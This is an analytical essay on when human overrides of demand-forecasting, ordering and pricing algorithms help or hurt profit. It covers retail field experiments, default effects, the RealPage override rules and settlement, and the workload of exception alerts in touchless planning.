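| Fourth to sixth | 6.2% | −0.003 to +0.018 (no clear effect) |
| Seventh | 1.5% | −0.041 |
| Eighth | 0.7% | −0.026 |
| Ninth | 0.4% | −0.006 (weak evidence) |
| Bottom tenth | 0.2% | +0.004 (no clear effect) |

The top two tenths of SKUs account for 97% of the net gain from overrides, largely because they also earn 83% of the gross margin.

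In the seventh, eighth and ninth groups, the merchants' changes lowered profit by a combined amount equal to about a tenth of the net gain. If the chain had barred changes to the parts in those groups, it would have earned slightly more and the merchants would have had almost a third fewer parts to review.

Merchants changed low-margin forecasts almost as often as high-margin ones, so lack of attention doesn't fully explain these losses. Among established products, their changes to low-margin forecasts were smaller, averaging 12.9% against 16.7% for high-margin ones. These resemble the small adjustments that Fildes and Goodwin found to be barely better than chance, though the appendix doesn't record why each merchant made each change.

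People may intervene more often on expensive products without making better decisions about them. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* describes a pharmacy chain that let local managers set prices. The managers didn't use this freedom for two months, and then tended to raise the prices of drugs that were already expensive. The paper treats such choices as possible signs of bias, so the car-parts result shouldn't be taken as a general rule that people judge expensive products well.

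### How good a change has to be

A person who changes a forecast adds her own errors as well as her knowledge. Kesavan and colleagues derive how good that knowledge must be for the change to be worthwhile.

Let e be the system's error, meaning its forecast minus actual demand, and let h be the amount the merchant adds, which is negative if she cuts the forecast. After her change the error is e + h. The variance of an error measures how widely it scatters around its average, and for a sum of two quantities

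var(e + h) = var(e) + var(h) + 2 cov(e, h).

The covariance, cov(e, h), is negative if she tends to cut forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. Without her, the variance would be var(e). So she reduces the noise only if var(h) + 2 cov(e, h) is below zero, which means

cov(e, h) < −½ var(h).

In the experiment, var(h) was 2,361.16, so the covariance had to be below −1,180.58. It was −2,064.82. The net change in variance was therefore

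2,361.16 − 2 × 2,064.82 = −1,768.48,

and the merchants passed the test comfortably.

Dividing 2,064.82 by 2,361.16 gives about 0.87, so when merchants cut a forecast by 10 units, it had been roughly 8.7 units too high on average. The condition requires only 5, which means people can adjust a forecast by almost twice as much as they should and still make forecasts less noisy.

The merchants overshot by far less than that. Shrinking every change by about an eighth would have been ideal, and would have reduced the variance by 1,806 instead of 1,768. The debiasing that Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets applied to planners' adjustments would have improved the merchants' changes little, at least on average across all products.

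A merchant with excellent information can easily fail the test. Suppose the system always misses by 10 units, too high half the time and too low the other half, and she always knows which. If she moves the forecast 25 units in the right direction each time, the error grows from 10 units to 15. In the formula, var(h) is 625, so the covariance would have to be below −312.5 to pass the test, but it is −250.

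Forecast error has two parts, noise and bias (a tendency to miss in the same direction). Mean squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias. A merchant who cuts a tenth off forecasts that always run too high improves accuracy without any special knowledge, and a programmer could make the same correction with one line of code. In this experiment, the average change was only 0.32, which is small compared with the variances above, so the improvement came from reducing noise.

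Kesavan and colleagues take the strongly negative covariance as evidence that merchants put private information into the forecasts, which fits what buyers said about their suppliers. But merchants could also produce it by correcting forecasts that make no sense. A merchant who sees a forecast of 300 for a part that has sold 100 a year for a decade can change it to 100 without hearing anything from a supplier. We can't tell from the variance figures how much each skill contributed, and a company that wants people to catch gross errors is relying mainly on their ability to spot implausible forecasts.

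### Why better accuracy need not mean more profit

The calculation above counts every unit of error equally, but errors on some products lose a shop more money than errors on others. If a merchant makes the forecast for an expensive part 5 units more accurate and the forecast for a cheap part 20 units less accurate, she adds 15 units of error in total. If each unit of error means a lost sale, and the shop earns 60 dollars on each expensive part and 2 dollars on each cheap one, she gains 300 dollars and loses 40.

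Something like this seems to have happened with established parts in the second experiment. Their overall scaled mean squared error was almost the same under automation (2.26) as with the merchants' changes (2.25). But the changes reduced the error by 0.55 for high-margin parts and increased it by 0.53 for low-margin ones. Neither shift is statistically convincing alone, but the difference between them is. Profit rose clearly on the high-margin parts and didn't change detectably on the others. An analyst who looked only at average accuracy would have missed this benefit.

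Stock also comes in whole units, which matters a lot when a shop sells one of an item per year. Suppose a shop carries a part only if it expects to sell at least one annually. Correcting a forecast from 0.2 to 0.8 removes a larger error than correcting one from 0.9 to 1.1, but only the second correction can earn anything, because it puts the part on the shelf. For this reason, and because running short usually costs more than having a unit left over, forecast accuracy is a fairly loose guide to profit in this trade.

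### Is it better to change inputs than outputs?

Buyers who rejected the software's output in one experiment lost money, while merchants who changed its input in the other made money. These results may not justify a general rule that people should correct forecasts and leave decisions to the algorithm.

The rule is plausible because a merchant may know a lot about demand and still be poor at turning that knowledge into an order, which requires weighing shortages against leftovers across hundreds of shops. Flicker (2025), summarised in the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, tested a method that corrects a manager's forecast for bias, converts it into a range of likely demand and uses that range to set an order. In eight experiments, the method did better than both people who placed orders directly and algorithms working without human input. But the improvement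 may come as much from the bias correction as from asking for a forecast.

How the company asks for the input matters too. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* compares asking a person for a complete forecast with asking how far to adjust the algorithm's forecast for information it doesn't use. The paper proves, in simplified models, that asking for the adjustment leads to more accurate predictions when people make random errors. One explanation is that a complete forecast requires people to re-estimate everything the algorithm already covers, which adds noise. In the alternator example, the useful answer is "add 40 for the warranties running out", while a guess at total demand would mostly repeat the software's estimate less accurately.

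People do not seem to make this separation unprompted. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) studied naive advice weighting, a form of the discounting described earlier in which someone mixes her own prediction with the algorithm's in fixed proportions, whether or not she has extra information. In one experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products, and this habit increased prediction error by 20% to 61%. Telling people which inputs the algorithm used cut the error by 25% in a second experiment, and steering them towards using only their private information cut it by 34% in a third.

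A buyer who trusts her own judgment equally on every part will defer too much to the software on new parts, where she has information it lacks, and too little on old ones. This fixed weighting would produce roughly the pattern Kesavan and Kushwaha saw in 2020. If that is the cause, the remedy is to help buyers recognize when they have extra information, and it could work whether they change a forecast or reject a decision.

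The bigger problem with the rule is that the two experiments differ in much more than the point of intervention. In the first, buyers could only accept or reject the removal of a part, so they couldn't respond to a mild doubt with a small adjustment, and they could err only by keeping too much. In the second, merchants could move a forecast up or down by a few per cent, and the chain was adding parts to shops as well as removing them.

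The two experiments also divided the work between people and the algorithm differently. The first tool was good at predicting which part would sell in which shop, and honouring a rejection discarded that prediction. The second experiment's appendix describes forecasts for whole SKUs, which suggests that merchants judged how well a part would sell and left the choice of shops to the algorithm. George Mason University reports that Kesavan and Kushwaha proposed a similar division after their first trial, with buyers choosing the products and the algorithm placing them. The 4.92% gain might therefore come from changing inputs, making graded changes, keeping people out of shop-level detail, or some mixture of these.

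A proper test would give the same merchants the same decisions and randomly assign whether they could edit the forecast or the order. Neither experiment did this. *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* comes a little closer, but only for accuracy, not profit. It compared several ways of combining human judgment with an algorithm, in a laboratory and in the field. A new method, in which the algorithm trains on human judgment over repeated rounds, was more accurate than either ordinary adjustment of the output or adding the judgment as another input, so using judgment as an input isn't always the best choice.

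In a single decision, the distinction between correcting an algorithm's input and correcting its output can vanish. The supplier receives the same order whether the planner corrects the forecast of 300 or the order for 313.5 that follows from it. The distinction also blurs over time, as CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026) explains for prices. When a manager overrides a price, customers respond to her price and the algorithm learns from their response, so her change to the output becomes part of the later input, whether she intended it or not.

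The strongest evidence against a simple rule comes from pricing, where people have raised profit by directly overriding an algorithm's prices. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments at the online fashion retailer Zalando. An algorithm there sets discounts of up to 70%, and category managers can replace them with deeper ones. The managers know fashion well, but each discount they propose applies in every country, while the algorithm can vary prices by country. At the time, their overrides covered about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue.

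In their first experiment, Huelden and colleagues took the half of the overrides that the company's own software predicted would do worst and blocked them for a random part of about 32,900 products in 12 countries, without the category managers knowing. Over 15 days, blocking the overrides raised prices by about 30%, cut sales by 65% and increased profit by 237%. The profit increase is so large partly because profit was low to start with, and one half of the sample was losing money on average.

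The second experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and blocked every override in the treated group. Among products for which managers had proposed a discount, profit fell by an estimated 13%, which could easily be chance. But the effect depended on the overrides' predicted quality. Blocking the better half cut profit by 32%, while blocking the worse half raised it by about 10%, though that increase could also be chance.

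So the better half of these output overrides earned the company money. Two-week trials may understate their value, because managers often discount clothes to avoid being stuck with them at the end of the season, and that benefit comes later.

Huelden and colleagues suggest using the predicted margin to block poor overrides and let good ones through. Their results support this for everyday pricing, but the filter has a weakness when the forecast is wrong, because the predicted margin comes from the company's algorithmic forecasts. Suppose a data error produces a forecast of 300 sales for a coat that will really sell 100, so the software recommends no discount. A manager notices the coats piling up and proposes 30% off. The filter uses the same forecast, so it would calculate that the discount gives away margin on coats that would have sold at full price, and block it.

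## What changes when recommendations take effect unless someone objects

In most of the studies so far, the company did not act on a recommendation until a person responded to it. Automatic mode can keep the same forecast, formula and screen, but the recommendation takes effect if the person does nothing.

### The effect of doing nothing

In advisory mode, the software drafts the order for 313.5 units overnight and puts it in the planner's queue. It stays there until she approves it, even if she is off sick, runs out of time or can't decide. In automatic mode, the software drafts the same order and shows it on the same screen, but sends it to the supplier at noon, even if she is off sick. To stop it, she has to open it, decide that it is wrong and act before noon.

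The planner has the same authority to reject an order in both modes, but companies have a good reason to prefer the automatic one. Suppose the system drafts 1,000 orders, ten of them wrong, and the planner leaves 100 of the 1,000 unreviewed. On average, 99 of those 100 are fine. In advisory mode, none of the 100 are placed, and the shop loses about 549 dollars on each good order, or some 54,000 dollars in all. In automatic mode, all 100 are placed, and the one bad order costs 376 dollars more than the right order would have.

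Blocking an order for 313.5 units still costs the shop more than letting it through. Blocking becomes the cheaper mistake only above 400 units, the point at which the leftovers cost (400 − 100) × 2 = 600 dollars, as much as an empty shelf. A sensible shop might therefore send ordinary orders automatically and hold very large ones until someone has reviewed them.

The best-known evidence on how strongly defaults affect people comes from pensions. Madrian and Shea (2001) studied a US company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement savings plan unless they opted out. Of these employees, 86% took part, compared with 49% of similar employees hired earlier, who had to sign up. Employees could join or leave under both rules. Companies pay planners to check orders, so defaults may well affect them less, but a planner with hundreds of orders and a noon deadline also has reason to leave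 recommendations unchanged.

### Hotel managers who leave the price alone

Field evidence from hotels shows people leaving prices unchanged when software only recommends changes. The economists Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, in *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations* (2022), studied mid-sized European hotels where managers decided whether to adopt an algorithm's recommended room prices. Managers often changed the price only after a delay. The economists used these delays to estimate how guests respond to prices, because the old price stayed in force for reasons that had little to do with demand.

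A recommendation that a manager hasn't adopted isn't necessarily one she has rejected. If she reviews prices on four days out of ten and agrees with every recommendation she reads, her hotel adopts 40% of them in advisory mode. If an equally busy manager disagrees with every recommendation she reads, but works at a hotel where recommendations take effect unless she objects, her hotel adopts 60%. Anyone comparing only these figures would wrongly conclude that the second manager trusts the software more.

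In a later paper, *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner argue that the effort of changing prices also affects what the algorithm should recommend. Suppose a room costs 100 euros, the best price is 104, and the manager ignores recommended changes of less than 5 euros. If the algorithm recommends 104, the price stays at 100. If it recommends 106, she accepts, and the price ends up 2 euros too high instead of 4 too low. An algorithm designed to bring prices close to the best one can therefore do better by recommending a different price, and in their model this leads managers to set prices that are not the best ones.

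They estimate what hotels could gain by letting the algorithm set prices directly. Automation would remove both the delay and the reason to skew the advice. But the delay gives a hotel some accidental protection. If a data error makes the algorithm recommend 40 euros for the room and the manager doesn't look until Thursday, the hotel sells no rooms at that price before then.

### Why a lower override rate is hard to interpret

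A company that has switched to automatic mode will probably see fewer overrides, and it may take this as a sign that the system is working. To override an order, a planner has to examine it, disagree with it and go to the trouble of changing it:

override rate = share examined × share of those she disagrees with × share of disagreements she acts on.

Suppose the system produces 1,000 orders a week, of which 100 are bad. The planner examines 80% of the orders and disagrees with a quarter of those, including every bad order she sees and some harmless ones. She overrides every order she disagrees with, which is 20% of all orders. The table shows three ways her override rate could fall to 8%.

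| What changed | Examined | Disagrees with | Acts on | Override rate | Bad orders made | Bad orders sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting point) | 80% | 25% | 100% | 20% | 100 | 20 |
| The model improved | 80% | 10% | 100% | 8% | 40 | 8 |
| She checks fewer orders | 32% | 25% | 100% | 8% | 100 | 68 |
| Overriding became harder | 80% | 25% | 40% | 8% | 100 | 68 |

The number of bad orders reaching suppliers falls from 20 to 8 if the model has improved, and more than triples if she checks less or gives up more easily. The override rate is the same in all three cases. Changing the default can easily reduce both her attention and her willingness to act, because she no longer has to open each order and must act before a deadline to change one.

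### How RealPage made rejecting harder than accepting

RealPage is the largest US provider of software that recommends apartment rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US government and several states sued it, alleging that it helped competing landlords align their rents, mainly by pooling their confidential data. The amended complaint, reprinted in the Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), describes in unusual detail how two RealPage systems, AIRM and YieldStar, handled overrides. No trial has tested the complaint's allegations, although many quote RealPage's own documents and staff.

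Every morning, the manager of an apartment building received a recommended rent for each floor plan, meaning a group of similar apartments. She could accept it, keep the previous day's rent or enter a different one. She could accept any number of recommendations at once, but she had to reject them one by one and give a written business reason each time. Keeping the previous day's rent counted as a rejection, so it also required a reason, whereas a hotel manager could leave a price unchanged with no effort.

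If a manager has 20 floor plans and explaining a rejection takes three minutes, she needs an hour to reject all 20 recommendations but only a few seconds to accept them. RealPage asked managers to finish by 9:30 in the morning.

RealPage also told managers that their explanation had to name something the model couldn't take into account, such as nearby construction or renovations in the building, and that simply preferring another price was not enough.

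Rejections then went to a pricing advisor, usually a RealPage employee. Some landlords used their own staff, but RealPage required them to take a course lasting several days and pass a written exam. Within an hour of the property manager's review, the advisor put through the prices that both agreed on. If the advisor disagreed with a rejection or the reason for it, the dispute went to the landlord's regional manager, who was typically the property manager's boss. The same happened if the property manager wanted to lower a rent that the model recommended raising. A manager who overrode the model could therefore spend three minutes typing and then have to defend the decision to her boss.

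Some of this friction is defensible. Many of the overrides at Zalando and at the first car-parts retailer lost money, and Balakrishnan and colleagues found that people predict better when steered towards information the algorithm lacks. RealPage's rule about reasons did roughly that. One of its clients also valued the advisors because they stopped property managers from acting on emotion.

The rule is much less suitable for catching gross errors. A manager may see that a rent is absurd without knowing why the software produced it or having a specific reason, such as local construction, to reject it. A manager who accepted an absurd rent didn't have to explain anything. Landlords who used the advisory service also agreed to judge the software by revenue growth instead of occupancy, and to change leasing agents' commissions to suit that goal. These terms would have made it harder for staff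 who were worried about empty apartments to argue for a lower rent.

RealPage made overriding slower but still allowed it. A company can also lock a price so that staff can't change it. Shareholders accused the house-buying business Zillow Offers of doing this with amounts it added to its bids.

### How auto-accept worked

With auto-accept on, the software automatically applied recommendations that stayed within set limits. According to the Department of Justice, the limits were 3% a day and 8% a week by default, but landlords could change them. They could also turn the feature off or choose partial auto-accept. If a recommendation exceeded the limit, partial auto-accept changed the rent by the maximum allowed. For example, if the daily limit was 4% and the software recommended a 5% increase, the rent rose by 4%.

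The partial setting makes a big difference when the software is badly wrong. Suppose an apartment rents for 2,000 dollars and a data error makes the software recommend 2,500, an increase of 25%. Under ordinary auto-accept, the recommendation exceeds the limits and waits for a person. Under partial auto-accept with the standard limits, the rent rises to 2,060 dollars on the first day, about 2,122 on the second, and the weekly limit of 2,160 on the third. If the error persists and nobody steps in, the rent reaches about 2,333 in the second week and 2,500 in the third. The limits only delay the full increase, which gives staff more time to notice the error.

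RealPage instructed staff in internal guidance to confirm that auto-accept was on when they set up a new client. In its training material, it described a plan to build enough trust that clients would let the feature run with very wide limits, which it equated with accepting everything. It taught advisors to suggest that landlords who didn't want auto-accept switch it on with limits of 0%, so that no change would go through automatically. With the feature already on, a landlord would be deciding how far to widen the limits rather than whether to automate.

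A landlord who later moved the two limits from 0% to 3% would have switched from advisory to automatic mode for most small changes, without changing anyone's job title or formal authority.

### How often landlords accepted

RealPage counted a recommendation as accepted if the final rent for a floor plan was within 1% of the recommended rent. By this definition, the Department of Justice puts the average acceptance rate for new leases between January 2017 and June 2023 at 40% to 50% across all landlords nationally. The rate rises quickly with a larger margin.

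| Gap between final and recommended rent | Gap on a recommended rent of $2,000 | Share of final rents |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1% (RealPage's definition) | up to $20 | 40–50% |
| Within 2.5% | up to $50 | nearly 60% |
| Within 5% | up to $100 | more than 85% |

Private lawsuits by renters allege a higher rate, with landlords adopting RealPage's prices 80% to 90% of the time. That can't be the national average under RealPage's 1% definition if the government's figure is right. It is close to the government's figure for rents within 5%, but the plaintiffs may not have used a 5% band. The two sets of figures shouldn't be averaged or treated as measures of the same thing.

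The wider bands are weak evidence of how much the software influenced landlords who only partly followed it, although the government cites them for that purpose. If the software recommends raising a rent from 2,000 to 2,060 dollars and the manager rejects the increase, the rent is still within 3% of the recommendation and counts toward the 85%. Since most rents change little from one day to the next, the 85% would also include many managers who ignored the software altogether.

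The 1% figure has two opposite weaknesses. It leaves out a manager who intended to cut the rent by 100 dollars but cut it by only 50 after seeing the recommendation. It also doesn't distinguish a rent that a manager chose from one that auto-accept put through while she was asleep.

The software would have influenced rents even if a manager had overridden every recommendation. She set the rent for the floor plan, and the software then calculated a price for each apartment and lease length. To avoid having too many leases end at once, it could raise the price of a 12-month lease, for example, without her approval. For landlords using a particular setting, it based this adjustment partly on confidential data about competitors' expiring leases. According to the government, the adjustment could only raise prices.

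### RealPage's reply and the settlement

RealPage has said publicly that customers are free to decline any recommendation and that critics have exaggerated how often they accept. Fortune (2025) also reported that landlords do not have to follow the suggestions. By the government's own figures, landlords departed from the recommendation by more than 1% at least half the time, so they could in fact decline. But declining was difficult, and the two sides were partly arguing about different things.

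RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025 without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing. In a statement quoted by RealPage, its lawyer denied wrongdoing and welcomed the government's willingness to approve product changes that the company had already made or planned.

Much of the settlement restricts the use of competitors' data, but several terms in the Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) deal directly with overrides:

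- RealPage may offer auto-accept only if each user sets the limits, including the largest increase and decrease.
- Any guardrail on how far a recommendation can move from the previous day's must be the same percentage in both directions, and the user must choose that percentage.
- The software may not prohibit, discourage or impede an override in any way.
- RealPage may not require landlords to accept recommendations or reward them for doing so, and it may not reward its own staff for getting them to accept.

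The term on guardrails matters for correcting mistakes as well as keeping rents down. Suppose recommendations can rise by 5% a day but fall by only 1%. A mistaken increase from $2,000 to $2,100 takes one day to appear and five days to reverse. If recommendations could also fall by 5%, the software could undo the increase the next day. The settlement applies a similar principle to the price range the software calculates for each floor plan. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains that recommendations could previously go above the top of this range but not below the bottom. Landlords must now be able to let them go equally far in either direction.

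These terms still allow auto-accept, but landlords must set the limits themselves instead of relying on RealPage's defaults. The terms don't cap these limits, so a landlord who sets them at 50% will have almost every recommendation accepted automatically. Many landlords may enter the 3% and 8% they are used to.

The terms also don't prevent pressure within the landlord's own company. Landlords may still use the software to record why staff rejected a recommendation, and a regional manager can still call to ask about it. This is often reasonable, because a company that doesn't record reasons can't learn which overrides help. But a property manager who expects the call has almost as much reason to click "accept" as before.

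*NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reported on 19 May that a federal judge in North Carolina had approved the settlement. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) calls the approval final in its headline and preliminary in its summary, but WSOC-TV, a Charlotte television station, also describes the approved document as a final judgment. The settlement lasts seven years, although the government can end it after four. A monitor will check compliance for at least three years. RealPage had 180 days from the entry of an accompanying court order to change its auto-accept and override features. If the court entered that order soon after the filing on 24 November 2025, the deadline fell in late May 2026.

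Other cases have continued. North Carolina's attorney general confirmed to WSOC-TV that the state's case against RealPage was still active, and Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that a group of states asked the court to reject RealPage's argument that the federal deal had made their claims moot. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a court filing of 15 October 2026 in the private Tennessee litigation recorded the approval of settlements worth nearly $360 million to renters.

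In July 2026 the government proposed a settlement that would extend part of the override rule to Willow Bridge, one of the landlords it had sued. The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) would bar the company from using any outside vendor's pricing software that requires it to accept recommended rents or pays it for accepting them. Willow Bridge could still use a price floor if it or the building's owner set the floor by hand and didn't base it on competitors' confidential data. It could not simply leave a vendor's floor in place.

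### Freedom to reject in *Gibson v. Cendyn*

In August 2025 a federal appeals court considered hotels' freedom to reject software's price recommendations in *Gibson v. Cendyn*. Hotel guests had sued the software company Cendyn and several operators of hotels on the Las Vegas Strip. The hotels licensed Cendyn's software, which recommended room prices, and the guests argued that these licences had unlawfully restrained competition and raised the prices they paid.

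The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the case. The licences didn't oblige the hotels to charge the recommended prices, and the court held that an ordinary licence of this kind did not restrain trade. The hotels' right to reject the recommendations therefore helped their defence, however often they used it.

The ruling doesn't create a general defence for software that people may override. By the time of the appeal, the guests had dropped their claim that the hotels had conspired with one another, so the court judged only the separate licences. The guests also didn't allege that Cendyn passed one hotel's confidential information to another, whereas pooled confidential data is central to the government's case against RealPage.

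US enforcement agencies have taken a stricter view of the freedom to reject recommendations. In March 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission told the court in a similar case about Atlantic City casino hotels that competitors can break the law by agreeing to use the same pricing recommendations, even if they sometimes depart from them. On that view, occasional overrides don't make the starting price independent. The court in the Las Vegas case had to decide whether the licences bound the hotels, which it could do without measuring how much time, paperwork or argument a revenue manager needed to set a different price.

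## Which automated decisions ever reach a reviewer

In exception-based review, which the trade calls touchless planning, planners review only the orders that an exception rule flags, so in practice they can't reject an order the rule never flags. Gartner (2025) describes touchless forecasting as removing the need for frequent manual inputs and regular human intervention.

### How the software sorts decisions

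In one example, a sales file is loaded three times, which results in an order for 313.5 units. The software scores the order by its value (about 1,570 dollars at 5 dollars a unit), by how much it exceeds the usual 113.5 units (176%), and by the confidence level of the 300-unit forecast behind it.

The software compares each score with a limit the company has set. If the limits are 5,000 dollars for value and 40% for change, the order passes on value but exceeds the limit for change, so it goes into a planner's queue. Orders within every limit go straight to the supplier.

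Companies can also exempt whole groups of products from routine review. Supply Chain Xchange's *Building trust in touchless planning* suggests sorting products by forecast value added, the effect of planners' past changes on forecast accuracy. Products go into a "touchless zone" if those changes did harm, a "touch zone" if they helped, and a mixed zone if they helped only slightly. The article cites a global drinks manufacturer where, in some markets, more than 90% of planners' significant adjustments failed to improve accuracy. It recommends starting with low-risk products, such as those with steady demand.

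This is sensible for ordinary forecasts. But a product that reliably sells 100 units would be among the first to become touchless, and its record probably includes no week when a planner caught a tripled sales file. The article recommends alerts to catch the forecasts that will go wrong, so such products depend heavily on the exception rules.

### How much planning is touchless

Most published figures come from software vendors and advisory firms. RELEX's *Touchless planning is critical, not optional* reports that manufacturers have reached "up to 98% touchless forecasts in certain categories". That is a maximum for favourable categories, so the average could be much lower. A person may still approve the order based on a touchless forecast.

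The only figures for the Chinese retailer JD.com come from articles reposted on the website BestHub, a weak source. One article gives an automatic replenishment rate of 85%. Another puts automated replenishment at over half of purchase volume and automated transfers between warehouses at 95%. Both replenishment figures could be right if software places most orders but people still place many of the largest.

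Gartner expects far less autonomy, and predicts that by 2030 only 5% of organisations automating some of their planning will make at least 10% of their planning decisions autonomously (Gibson, 2026, *Supply chain autonomous planning will see gradual growth*). The prediction covers strategic decisions, such as supply network design, as well as routine orders, so it doesn't directly contradict RELEX's 98%. Spending is a poor guide to autonomy, because many organisations have already spent heavily. Gartner surveyed 243 senior leaders in late 2025, and 83% of their organisations had spent at least $3 million on automating planning.

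Manhattan Associates sells forecasting software, but in *The Reality of "Touchless" Demand Forecasting* (2025) it considers fully touchless forecasting unlikely within five to ten years. The analyst firm BARC found that the share of companies using AI for predictive planning and forecasting rose from 11% to 27% in a year, but this figure measures adoption, not how much of the work runs without human intervention.

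### What each exception rule misses

| The rule checks | It holds back | It lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Orders above a set sum | Small bad orders, including orders that are far too small |
| Change | Forecasts far from recent levels | Gradual errors, and forecasts that should have changed but didn't |
| Confidence | Forecasts the model rates as uncertain | Wrong forecasts the model rates as reliable |
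| Past accuracy | Products with poor recent forecasts | New faults, until sales figures arrive |

A value limit does not protect against a sales file that fails to load. If the missing data lowers the forecast to 30 units, the shop orders 43.5 units, worth about 218 dollars. That value is too low to trigger a review, but customers want 100 units, so the shop loses about 339 dollars of profit.

A change limit of 20% a week will not stop a faulty forecast that grows by 10% a week, even though the forecast triples in 12 weeks. The limit also does not help when someone forgets to enter a promotion, because the forecast stays at 100 while demand rises to 300.

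Confidence limits fail when the data are consistently wrong. If the sales file has loaded three times every week since spring, the records show steady sales of 300 instead of 100, and the model will probably assign very high confidence to its next forecast.

*Demand-Driven Asset Reutilization Analytics* (2022) describes a rule based on past accuracy, for forecasts of product returns. For the last three months, it calculates

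percentage deviation = (actual − forecast) / actual × 100,

and issues a warning if the deviation exceeds a limit. A forecast of 300 against sales of 100 gives −200%, which is hard to miss. But the software can calculate this only after the selling period, when the surplus units are already on the shelf. If the "actual" sales come from the same tripled file, they also read 300 and the forecast looks perfect.

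A company can combine all four rules to send more bad orders to the queue, but this will also add more good ones, and planners have limited time to read them.

### Ten planners and 2,236 alerts

Suppose a retailer's software makes 200,000 decisions a day and 0.2% of them, or 400, are seriously wrong. An alert catches 60% of the wrong ones and also flags 1% of the sound ones:

real alerts = 400 × 0.60 = 240

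false alerts = 199,600 × 0.01 = 1,996.

About 11% of the 2,236 alerts flag a bad decision. Only 1% of sound decisions trigger an alert, but most alerts are still false because there are 499 sound decisions for every bad one.

Ten planners who each review 60 alerts a day get through 600, at eight minutes per alert in an eight-hour day. If they take them in random order, they see

600 × 240 / 2,236 ≈ 64 errors,

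or 16% of the 400. If they recognise 70% of those and stop them all in time, they catch about 45, or 11%. Even perfect judgement would raise the total only to 64, because the other 336 errors never reach anyone.

The table compares hiring more planners, making the alert more sensitive, and making it stricter, using assumed detection and false alarm rates.

| Arrangement | Alerts | Errors seen | Errors caught | Share of all errors |
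|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2,236 | 64 | 45 | 11% |
| Twice as many planners | 2,236 | 129 | 90 | 23% |
| More sensitive alert (catches 80%, flags 2% of sound decisions) | 4,312 | 45 | 31 | 8% |
| Stricter alert (catches 40%, flags 0.2% of sound decisions) | 559 | 160 | 112 | 28% |

The stricter alert flags fewer of the errors, but planners catch more than twice as many because they can read the whole queue. A manager who tightens the limits after every missed error, so that the alert flags more decisions, may therefore make the next miss more likely. How well a stricter alert works in practice depends on how many false alarms it removes for each real error it no longer flags.

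Companies rarely publish their alert volumes. The nearest retail evidence is *A generic framework for decision support in retail inventory management* (Zietsman and van Vuuren, 2022), which searched one retailer's sales history for exceptional demand. It found exceptional demand in 100% of SKUs using daily data, 89% to 99% using weekly data and 4% to 23% using quarterly data. These were unusual past sales rather than alerts sent to planners, but they suggest that a company checking daily figures could easily flag almost everything it sells.

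The evidence on how people respond to too many alerts is better, though it comes from engineers who maintain machine-learning systems. In the interviews reported in *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), false alerts were the most commonly discussed problem in handling data errors, and some teams silenced them. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes the same response at Meta, where software notified an engineer whenever the share of filled-in values for any input fell by more than 30%. With tens of thousands of inputs, this produced so many false alarms that engineers silenced them and eventually abandoned the method. If planners did the same with a queue that is 89% false alarms, the exception rule would still be in place, but nobody would read its results.

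Figures on planners' workloads are just as limited. RELEX reports that the planning team at one customer, the British bakery manufacturer Finsbury Food Group, handles double its previous workload with one extra person, but doesn't give the team's size. Each planner's workload would have risen by a third if the team grew from two people to three, but by 82% if it grew from ten to eleven. The figure also doesn't show how many exceptions each planner reviews or how long each review takes.

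### Reading the expensive alerts first

The ten planners can do much better without working faster if they start with the alerts that involve the most money. Suppose one error in ten would cost 10,000 dollars and the rest 200 dollars each, and false alerts appear to involve the same amounts in the same proportions. The queue contains about 224 high-stakes alerts, 24 of which are real errors. The planners read all of these first and spend the rest of the day on 376 of the other alerts, about 40 of which are real errors.

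The reviewers still see 64 errors and catch 45, but the errors they catch would have cost about $174,000, up from $53,000. All of the day's errors together would have cost $472,000, so the share of losses prevented rises from 11% to 37%.

*A new perspective on classification* (Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues, 2022) tested ways of choosing which cases staff should handle when they can't handle all of them. It used 14 datasets from fraud detection, credit scoring, marketing and customer retention. A model trained to rank cases by payoff had an average expected-profit score of 0.36, compared with 0.21 for an ordinary classifier. A model trained to rank by likelihood alone was right slightly more often than the payoff model (66% against 61%) but scored only 0.25 on profit. None of the datasets concerned inventory, but they involve the same shortage of reviewers.

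In planning, the money at risk is hard to measure. Ranking orders by value puts the mistaken order for 43.5 units near the bottom, because an order that is much too small also has a low value. A better measure is the estimated loss if the order is wrong, including lost sales, multiplied by the chance that it is wrong.

Existing designs use rougher measures. The supermarket system in *Flowr* ranks alerts by operational urgency and recommends an action for each. In *Phorecaster 365*, Kazemzadeh and Naderi (2026) propose ordering a queue of drug-sales forecasts by sales volume, recent bias, size of change and width of the forecast range. They have tried this design only on synthetic data.

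### When the error is too small to flag

Alerts can miss a small error even when it affects many forecasts. Suppose the software sends an alert when a forecast changes by more than 20%, and a faulty data feed raises 30,000 forecasts by 8%. If those forecasts would otherwise have stayed level, the software sends no alerts.

For the product in the running example, the forecast rises from 100 to 108 and the order from 113.5 to 121.5. The larger order raises the expected cost of shortages and leftovers by only about 3.70 dollars, which is not worth eight minutes of a planner's wages to correct. But if all 30,000 products are similar, the total loss is about 110,000 dollars, roughly the same as the loss from 290 tripled orders. If the feed were wrong by 16%, still under the limit, the loss would be about 390,000 dollars, because costs rise faster the further an order gets from the best quantity.

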